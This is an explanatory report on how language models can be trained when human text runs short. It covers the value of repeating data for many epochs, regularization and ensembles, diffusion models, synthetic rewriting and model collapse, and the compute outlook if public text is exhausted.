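Extra passes over the same text can make a model worse, but the formula doesn't allow for this. Before fitting its constants, the team left out runs where this had clearly happened. For models trained for 44 epochs, the formula predicted a loss much lower than the actual loss.

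### What is a second pass worth?

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula for it. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web text for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. The models processed between 5 and 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

They compared each model with two others of the same size that made only one pass. The first trained on the same unique text, which shows how much the extra passes helped. The second processed the same total number of tokens, all of them new, which shows what the lack of new text cost. They then estimated U_eq, the amount of new text that would give the same loss as the repeated text:

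value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

Here D includes the repeats, so it equals R times U. A value of 1 means repeated text is as good as new text, and 0 means it is useless.

A model of about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a loss that would have taken 46.2 billion tokens without repetition. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 new tokens per repeated token. With this much data, more text hardly changes the loss, so a 0.2% error in the loss could put this estimate anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

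In the main set of runs, a second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. Later passes were worth less, especially when the model had little text for its size. After eight passes, repeated tokens were worth, on average, about 0.65 times as much as new ones at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

The average value fell to one half after about this many epochs:

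R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Repeated text is worth half as much as new text, on average, at about 5.5 epochs with 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 epochs with 300. Model size made almost no difference when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed. The last pass is worth less than half as much as new text, because the average includes the earlier, more useful repeats.

The 2023 formula is more optimistic: the average value falls to one half only after about 25 epochs. The difference may come partly from the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues left out, and partly from Chai and Xiong's training method, which included nothing specific to discourage memorization. Even on the newer figures, a dataset at R_c is worth about three times its size with 20 tokens per parameter and almost six times with 300. The gain of up to fivefold that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for in their estimate of the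 stock is therefore reasonable.

Repeating text can also make a model worse. Chai and Xiong compared 80 models with a measured single pass over the same text, and 21 ended up worse than if they had stopped after that pass. Nearly all of those 21 had made 8 or 16 passes with little text per parameter.

### Why do larger models tolerate fewer passes?

A larger model can memorize more of a fixed dataset, so it starts to overfit sooner. Chai and Xiong found that a single quantity predicted the cost of repetition in their main set of runs:

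z = (R − 1) × N/U

It is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. N includes the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of very small models. Compared with training on new text at equal compute, repetition raised the loss by about

0.0203 × z^1.07

This loss is in bits per byte, the prediction error per byte of text instead of per token. The models scored around 1, and an increase of 0.01 equals an increase of about 0.03 in the per-token units used elsewhere.

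If a model with 100 million parameters makes 11 passes over a billion tokens, it has ten extra passes and ten unique tokens per parameter, so z is 1. A model with a billion parameters reaches the same z after two passes over the same text.

Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes repeatedly on the same billion tokens. The five largest showed clear signs of getting worse, while the three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed none even after 64 epochs.

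| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Loss after 1 epoch | Lowest measured loss | Loss after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.106 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 1.084 | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 1.095 | 0.993 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.550 |

The largest model still had the lowest loss as long as training stopped after about four passes. After 32 passes, it was much worse than after one.

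The best number of epochs changed little when the dataset grew in proportion to the model. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer can therefore apply the best number from a small model to a larger one only if the dataset grows in the same proportion.

This explains several results that had seemed to conflict. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs did almost no harm. With 20 tokens per parameter in total, four epochs means five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 0.6 and the loss rises by only about 0.01 bits per byte. In 2023, Xue and others found that repetition hurt larger models more, but they gave models of different sizes the same dataset, so z grew with model size. In 2022, Hernandez and others found that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly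 damaged a model. In that case, z is very large for the small part of the data that was repeated.

Chai and Xiong also estimated how to divide compute between model size and passes over the data. By their fit, a developer with a billion unique tokens should increase both together up to about 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, after which more compute raises the loss. This holds only within the range of their main runs, where models processed at least five tokens per parameter. The 2-billion-parameter model in the table processed about two tokens per parameter at its best and still did better than every smaller one. So using a larger model for only a few passes can still improve results beyond the 297-million-parameter limit, but it takes a lot of compute.

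### Does it matter how the text is repeated?

Two models can make the same number of passes over the same text and end up with very different losses, depending on how the repeats are spaced. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the order of the blocks within each pass changed it by less than 0.01.

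Spreading repeats over more of the data also helped a little. With the same amount of unique text, a model's loss was 0.004 lower when half of its training data came from text used twice than when a third came from text used four times.

Repetition starts to hurt sooner when the text is predictable. In a comparison of seven sources, the loss on books had not started to rise after 16 epochs, while the loss on computer code was 0.16 above its lowest point. A developer who mixes sources should probably repeat the code less often than the prose.

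Splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass makes the repetition less exact. This made results slightly worse at up to four epochs, but at 16 epochs it lowered the loss by 0.154, which undid only part of the damage from heavy repetition.

### Can better training get more from the same text?

Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, the two most common forms of regularization, which are methods for reducing overfitting. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps counteracting the shrinkage. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

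In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model trained on a fixed dataset could get with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after the team tuned the number of epochs for each.

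The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times higher. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained for eight passes over text with a seventh of a token per parameter, so z was about 49. That much repetition should more than double the loss according to Chai and Xiong's formula, yet this was the team's best single model. The limits on repetition therefore depend heavily on the training method, and the constants measured without weight decay don't apply to models trained with a lot of it.

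The team improved on this with ensembles, groups of models whose predictions they averaged. The models were the same size and trained on the same text, but they started from different random parameters and saw the text in a different order, so each learned slightly different patterns. Once the total size was large enough, an ensemble did better than a single model with the same total number of parameters. For example, two models with 300 million parameters did better together than one with 600 million.

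The table shows how much more data the usual method would have needed to match each approach. The usual method already included repetition, so these gains are in addition to any gain from repeating text.

| Method | Best model actually trained | Projected for unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09x | 2.29x |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75x | 5.17x |

The right-hand column comes from extending fitted curves to infinitely large models and ensembles, so the middle column is firmer evidence. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the gains would persist with more data.

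These gains take a lot of compute. The best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as a single compute-optimal pass over the same 200 million tokens. An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every model has to process each request. The team could avoid most of that extra compute by training one small model on the original data and text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model of the same size.

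An experiment on mathematics gave a much larger figure. The team continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but it had improved other training settings for the ensemble and not for the comparison model. Those settings and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so they account for more than half of the improvement.

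### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

An ordinary language model predicts the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks. During training, it hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and predicts the missing ones from the text on both sides. To write, it starts with all blanks and fills them in over several steps. Because the blanks change on every pass, the model has new predictions to learn from each time it sees the same passage.

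Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The team fitted the 2023 formula to both kinds and found an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for ordinary ones. By that fit, diffusion models can train on the same text for up to 100 epochs and benefit almost as much as they would from new text.

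Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, training models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on 0.5 billion to 96 billion unique tokens. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion, so the team estimated a more than threefold gain in data efficiency. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. However, ordinary models did better for the same compute when new text was plentiful.

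Later work suggests that diffusion models had most of this advantage because the ordinary models they were compared with had too little regularization. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and tested them on six sets of questions about language and common sense.

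| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, usual weight decay (0.1) | 46.8% |
| Diffusion model | 48.1% |
| Ordinary model, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary model, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

An ordinary model that received partly hidden text but still predicted the next token scored 48.0%, almost the same as diffusion. Gao and colleagues concluded that hiding tokens was the main reason diffusion models worked well with repeated text, and that other kinds of regularization could have the same effect.

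The diffusion teams had considered this explanation. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise or dropout helped ordinary models but did not close the gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that it did not help at all. Differences in where dropout was applied, and at what rate, may explain the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied it to attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, at rates of 25% to 75%. Gao and colleagues also found that dropout in attention did little for test scores. Their large gain came from a low rate of dropout in the layers between the attention steps.

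*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of diffusion and ordinary language models. With 257 million parameters, 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the diffusion model's lead had mostly disappeared. The ordinary model was not necessarily better, because the diffusion figure is an upper limit on that model's true loss. The team had tuned the weight decay for ordinary models only, so a better-tuned diffusion model might still reach a lower loss.

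Hiding tokens still helped when combined with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage both intact and with some tokens hidden, which takes about twice the compute per step. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, adding the hidden-token copies lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimated that the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. It also raised the score on a set of yes-or-no questions by ten points, but this is weak evidence because the model trained without it scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

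To estimate the gain in data, Xu and colleagues needed a new scaling law. The standard one adds separate penalties for model size and data, so a shortage of text should cost every model the same amount. In their experiments, it cost larger models more. They fitted

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

where ρ controls how sharply the main bottleneck changes from model size to data. Its typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the standard law. But its fitted floor for strongly regularized models, E, was only 0.31, while Kim and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.9 to 2.0 on text from the same web dataset. The new law may work well between 100 million and 400 million tokens, but it is a poor guide to what would happen with trillions.

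### How far are these experiments from the largest models?

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and so are the datasets.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Unique tokens | Estimated gain in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | up to 178 billion | 3.7x from four epochs |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | up to tens of billions | about 3x to 6x at R_c |
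| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion, in ensembles of five | 0.2 to 1.6 billion | 2.1x to 3.75x measured, beyond ordinary repetition |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.1 to 0.4 billion | 1.3x, beyond strong weight decay |
| Ni and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.5 to 96 billion | over 3x, disputed |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as many as in the largest dataset Kim and colleagues used. The largest training run described here, probably the diffusion model for Python, used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would use more than 6,000 times as much compute.

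The finding that a few passes over the same text do little harm is the most likely to hold for large models. Results from models with 23 million to 8.7 billion parameters support it, and the harm seems to depend mainly on the ratio of text to parameters, which is similar in much larger models. Training a compute-optimal model on four passes over the world's roughly 100 trillion unique tokens of good public text would take about a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, so a developer would run out of compute well before reaching the 16-fold ceiling.

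For the same reason, methods that need thousands of times more compute are of little use for training on the whole web. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which diffusion models overtake ordinary ones grows as the amount of unique data to the power of 2.17, so ten times the data takes about 150 times the compute. For 100 million tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which many university groups could afford. For 100 trillion, it gives 5 × 10³² FLOP, a million times the compute used to train Grok 4. Extending the formula that far is very speculative, but the method would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high. Intensive reuse makes much more sense for a small language or a specialized field, where a developer may have plenty of compute but only a few hundred million tokens.

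Many of the largest models are also sparse, and repetition may hurt them more. Ni and colleagues trained ordinary models for 96 epochs on a billion tokens. A sparse model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse than non-sparse models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A leading developer is unlikely to repeat data nearly that many times, and the result doesn't settle whether z should count a sparse model's total parameters or only its active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for any one token, so this choice would change the predicted harm from repeating its data by about the same factor.

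## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

Once repeating a corpus stops helping, a developer can have a model write more text, called synthetic data. In experiments, mixtures of human and synthetic text often train better models than human text alone. On general text, synthetic data alone usually does no better than human text and sometimes does much worse. The results depend on how the developer makes the synthetic text and on what the model writing it has already learned.

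### Where does the new information come from?

People use "synthetic data" for four practices that supply different things.

In rewriting, a model restates a human-written document, for example by turning a web page into an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, and the model changes the wording and format. It may also add facts it learned elsewhere or introduce mistakes.

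A model can also generate text from a prompt without a source document, for example when asked to write a textbook chapter on magnetism. Everything in the chapter then comes from the model's training. The chapter may be clearer than the many web pages that explain magnetism badly, but it contains little information that wasn't already on the web.

In mathematics and programming, developers often have a model make many attempts and keep only those that pass a check, such as running the program. The check adds information about which attempts are right. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can't solve it reliably, but a model trained on the successful attempt can learn the solution.

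Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the student benefits from the data and compute used to train its teacher. This can help a developer with weaker models, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use.

Most rewriting experiments use an outside model trained on far more text than the experiment allows the student, so some of the benefit may come from distillation.

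### How does model collapse happen?

The best-known worry about synthetic data is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a process in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases.

Suppose a human corpus has 1,000 sentences, including 100 rare facts that appear once each. A model learns all the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences by drawing at random. The chance that a particular rare fact never comes up is

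(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

About 37 of the 100 facts therefore disappear. If the next model trains only on the new sentences, it cannot recover the lost facts, and it loses more when it writes its own 1,000 sentences.

| Text | Rare facts remaining, on average |
|---|---|
| Human corpus | 100 |
| 1st generation | 63 |
| 2nd generation | 47 |
| 5th generation | 27 |
| 10th generation | 16 |

These models learn the frequencies perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from drawing a limited sample. After enough generations, only one sentence is left, repeated 1,000 times. Real models also make errors in learning the frequencies, which can speed up the loss.

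Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. They did this for nine generations and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). The model fine-tuned on human text had a perplexity of 34. When later generations were trained without human text, perplexity rose by roughly 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

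The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The models generated text with beam search, which drops rare cases faster than random sampling would. More importantly, a developer has no reason to throw away the human text.

### Does keeping the human text prevent collapse?

In the worked example, it does. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the training data, every rare fact keeps at least one mention.

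Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with model-written text and adding model-written text to the old data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation of models wrote a new dataset of the same size. The loss rose with every generation when the new dataset replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new dataset to the old data. A further test showed that the larger amount of data did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the synthetic dataset grew at the same rate but replaced everything before it.

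The team also proved a result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, because its data is a small part of a growing total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

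These experiments have limits too. OpenAI models wrote TinyStories, the "real" text in the experiments. The team's image models also got slowly worse as data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Synthetic data can increase a model's error even when that error stays bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for simplified models, that mixing in synthetic data generally does harm unless its share shrinks toward zero. But the comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who is short of text would instead keep all the real examples and add synthetic ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, points out that when synthetic data accumulates alongside human data in this way, the error stays bounded even as the human share falls toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows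 that accumulation prevents collapse when models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models still collapse severely.

### How much synthetic text should a developer mix in?

Collapse experiments use deliberately extreme conditions. The more practical evidence comes from training models once on different mixtures.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web pages with two kinds of rewritten pages and with textbook chapters that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote from keywords. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text was much better than either alone, and at larger data budgets, models trained on the mixture reached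 the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text.

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in small experiments and grew with scale. An 8-billion-parameter model produced better rewrites than a 3-billion-parameter model, but using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

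This study used an unfiltered web crawl, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could do with less compute.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested larger models in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text, mostly rewritten from good pages. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, against 56.6% with web text alone, and it needed only 23 billion tokens to match the score that the web-only model reached after 180 billion. Here too, the pages used for rewriting were filtered more heavily than the baseline's web text. The speed-up was 2.7 times when the comparison was with another synthetic dataset made from good pages.

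| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Best synthetic share | Benefit over human text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | about 30% | Same loss 5 to 10 times as fast |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40% (the only share in the main test) | Same test score 7.7 times as fast |
| *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) | 6 billion | 12.5% at 3 billion, 25% at 6 billion | Better results, without a stronger model as the source |
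| Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* | 22 billion | 32% | 7% lower loss at equal compute |

Only the last of these studies charges the developer for the rewriting. Roberts and colleagues count the total compute as

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

The rewriter has N_r parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two for each token it writes. If it is as large as the model being trained, rewriting a token and training on it takes two-thirds more compute than training on a human-written one. If it is a tenth of the size, this takes about 7% more. The best value of R, the share of rewritten tokens, rose with compute, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

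Their 22-billion-parameter model is an example of hidden distillation. Its average loss over 16 kinds of text fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte when 32% of its training text was rewritten. A third of that improvement came from computer code, which was in the rewriter's training data but mostly missing from the web corpus. The loss fell by only about 1% on Wikipedia text and did not fall at all on two of the web collections. Still, a model can outperform its rewriter. This one predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

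### What do developers say they use?

Many developers of open-weight models say they train on rewritten text, but few publish what share of their training data it makes up. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, collects some of the figures. About 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic, drawn from a pool of roughly 400 billion tokens. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens in total, so its training must have repeated that pool about ten times. Models wrote 1.9 trillion tokens of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, or about 30% of the dataset. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on trillions of tokens of rewritten text, according to the lecture.

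DatologyAI also lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten text that researchers can use to study the practice.

Code is a large part of this supply because a computer can check it. For Phi-4, Microsoft had a model write problems to go with existing code and kept the pairs that matched. Nvidia released 340 billion tokens of synthetic code, some of it translated from one programming language to another. Running a translated program can catch many errors, but the program can still give wrong answers in cases nobody tested.

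Mathematical text is also easier to check than most prose. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method for turning web documents into mathematics training data. But according to Roberts and colleagues, the gains from it level off at around 300 billion tokens, and larger models need fewer tokens.

### Is it better to rewrite a small corpus or repeat it?

When human text is scarce, the most important comparison is between a model trained on repeated human text and one trained on the same text plus rewrites. Three studies made this comparison.

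| Study | Parameters | Unique human tokens | Repeated | With rewrites | All new human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb* | 1 billion | 10 billion | 45.5% | 49.2% | 46.2% |
| Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* | 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* | 0.3 billion | 0.2 billion | loss 3.55 | loss 3.41 | not tested |

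Rewriting did better each time. In the top two rows, which give average test scores, it even beat new human text. A larger supply of words can't explain that. The likely reasons are that rewriting puts facts into a form closer to the tests and that the rewriter adds its own knowledge. Yu and Xiong trained their rewriter to produce text that resembled what a model learns from a collection of question-and-answer tasks, and the repeated text didn't have this advantage.

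The bottom row is a stricter test because Kim and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the weight decay for the repeated text, and measured loss on ordinary web text. Under these conditions, adding rewritten documents helped as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. Inserting model-written explanations into the documents raised this to 1.80 times. But the gain from rewriting took 32 versions of every document, or about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, and only matched the gain from about 96 million new human tokens.

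All three studies used an outside rewriter. Roberts and colleagues came closest to removing this problem. They used 5 billion tokens of educational web text and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on a single pass over the same text, then taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. They trained the final model on a mixture of original and rewritten text and subtracted the compute used for rewriting from its budget.

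At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites reached a lower loss than any number of passes over the human text alone. Repetition started to do harm after about three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% when the budget allowed three passes and 71% when it allowed 24. For question answering, however, repetition was slightly better than mixing up to a budget of six passes.

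This is the best evidence that rewriting a corpus gets more out of it than repeating it, but the budget doesn't count the training of the rewriter, and the benefit was smaller on a different web dataset. Strong weight decay also lets models benefit from many more passes over the same data, so a baseline with stronger weight decay might have narrowed the difference.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a less favorable conclusion with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They estimated the most that unlimited repetition or paraphrasing could add to a corpus, as a multiple of its size:

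R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful, and it falls much faster for paraphrasing. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give these ceilings.

| Parameters | From repetition | From paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 times the corpus | 18 times |
| 190 million | 6 times | 3 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |

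Qin and colleagues expect, by extrapolation far beyond their data, that paraphrasing will be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. The 22-billion-parameter model above did benefit from rewrites, although it had plenty of human text and an outside rewriter. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the cases where repetition worked better, Qin and colleagues had far more text per parameter than the 3-billion-parameter model that benefited from its own rewrites, which had fewer than two unique tokens per parameter. Their formula also assumes that extra passes over the same text never do harm.

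A developer with a small corpus should probably repeat it a few times, since that requires nothing extra, and then add varied rewrites while keeping the originals. Tramel reports that Kimi K2's developers found ten different rewrites, each used once, to be at least as good as one rewrite used ten times.

### What can synthetic text not supply?

Rewriting a corpus can help a model learn its contents. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained models on synthetic questions about a small collection of documents and on retellings of them. The original documents contained all the facts needed for the answers. The models' answers kept improving up to 700 million training tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model did 4.4% better than one that looked up passages as it answered.

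No study described here shows that rewriting added true facts missing from both the corpus and the model doing the rewriting. Checking a model's output can establish something new in mathematics or code, but no comparable check exists for most questions about history, medicine or a local dialect. A model trained on very little text in a language can't become fluent by training on its own output, as the failure of self-distillation on Odia showed.

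When a model rewrites a document, the material it adds without a source is often wrong. Yu and Xiong had a 1-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 documents into questions and answers, and 57% of the answers were incorrect or had no support in the document. After they trained the model with a reward for faithfulness, 96% of its outputs were faithful. Without that reward, the average test score of a 400-million-parameter model fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. Even the faithful rewrites were somewhat more predictable than human writing, so they had lost some of its variety.

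The long-term effects are also unknown. The controlled runs described here used at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The large mixture studies covered only one round of training, but future web crawls will contain text from several generations of models. Perhaps a quarter of the crawled text will be model-written by 2026. The experiments that followed many generations used models with at most 125 million parameters.

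## Would a shortage of text slow AI progress?

A developer that has trained a compute-optimal model on all 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and can't find more, can still train larger models on the same text. This is called undertraining. Using a simple model, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the gains from undertraining would level off at the equivalent of compute-optimal training with up to 100 times more compute. Reaching that level would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expected undertraining to sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years.

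### What can larger models achieve on the same text?

The scaling law puts a ceiling on how much a larger model can gain from a fixed amount of text. In a compute-optimal model, the size penalty and the data penalty are about equal, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only about half of the loss above the floor, E. With unlimited text, a developer could achieve the same reduction using roughly 50 times the compute.

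The table uses the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. The right-hand column shows how much extra compute would bring the same improvement if text were unlimited.

| Compute, with text fixed | Equivalent compute, with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| Unlimited | 56 times |

The first tenfold increase is fairly well spent, but going from 100 to 1,000 times the compute is worth less than a doubling.

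No developer is near the start of this table. A compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens would take about 50 times the compute of Grok 4. The AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that training compute would grow by about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 3.7 years and a thousandfold increase 5.5 years, which fits the estimate of three to six years. But Redwood Research also expected this growth to slow around 2029, as investment and chip factories reached their limits. The same gains would then take longer.

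The lower rows are also less reliable than the first. With 100 times the compute, the model would have about 0.2 tokens per parameter. The 2022 models trained on so little text per parameter did much worse than the formula predicts. Strong weight decay might help, though Kim and colleagues tested it only on tiny datasets.

The calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Since the text a compute-optimal model needs grows with the square root of compute, a year of better methods is like training a correspondingly larger model on 1.6 times as much text. Datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so better methods at this pace would make up for only part of the lost growth.

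### How much past progress came from better data?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that most of the recent progress came from better training data. Its main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

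Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one public dataset and one public training recipe (a model design and its training settings). The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection filtered with a classifier.

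The team trained models from scratch on combinations of these datasets and recipes with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the best model size for each. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute the newer data or the newer recipe needed to reach the same score.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Gain per year |
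|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. The team concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Independent gains should multiply to about 44x, but the yearly rate for both together implies only 15x. The gains may overlap, or the estimates may be noisy, so the exact split is uncertain.

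This is even less certain for large models. The team's biggest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only the best text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text and needs more text than a strict filter leaves. Many recipe improvements also matter only at scale, because they keep long training runs stable or let a model run across thousands of processors. The team tuned the learning rate but few other settings, which may have made some recipes perform worse than they could have.

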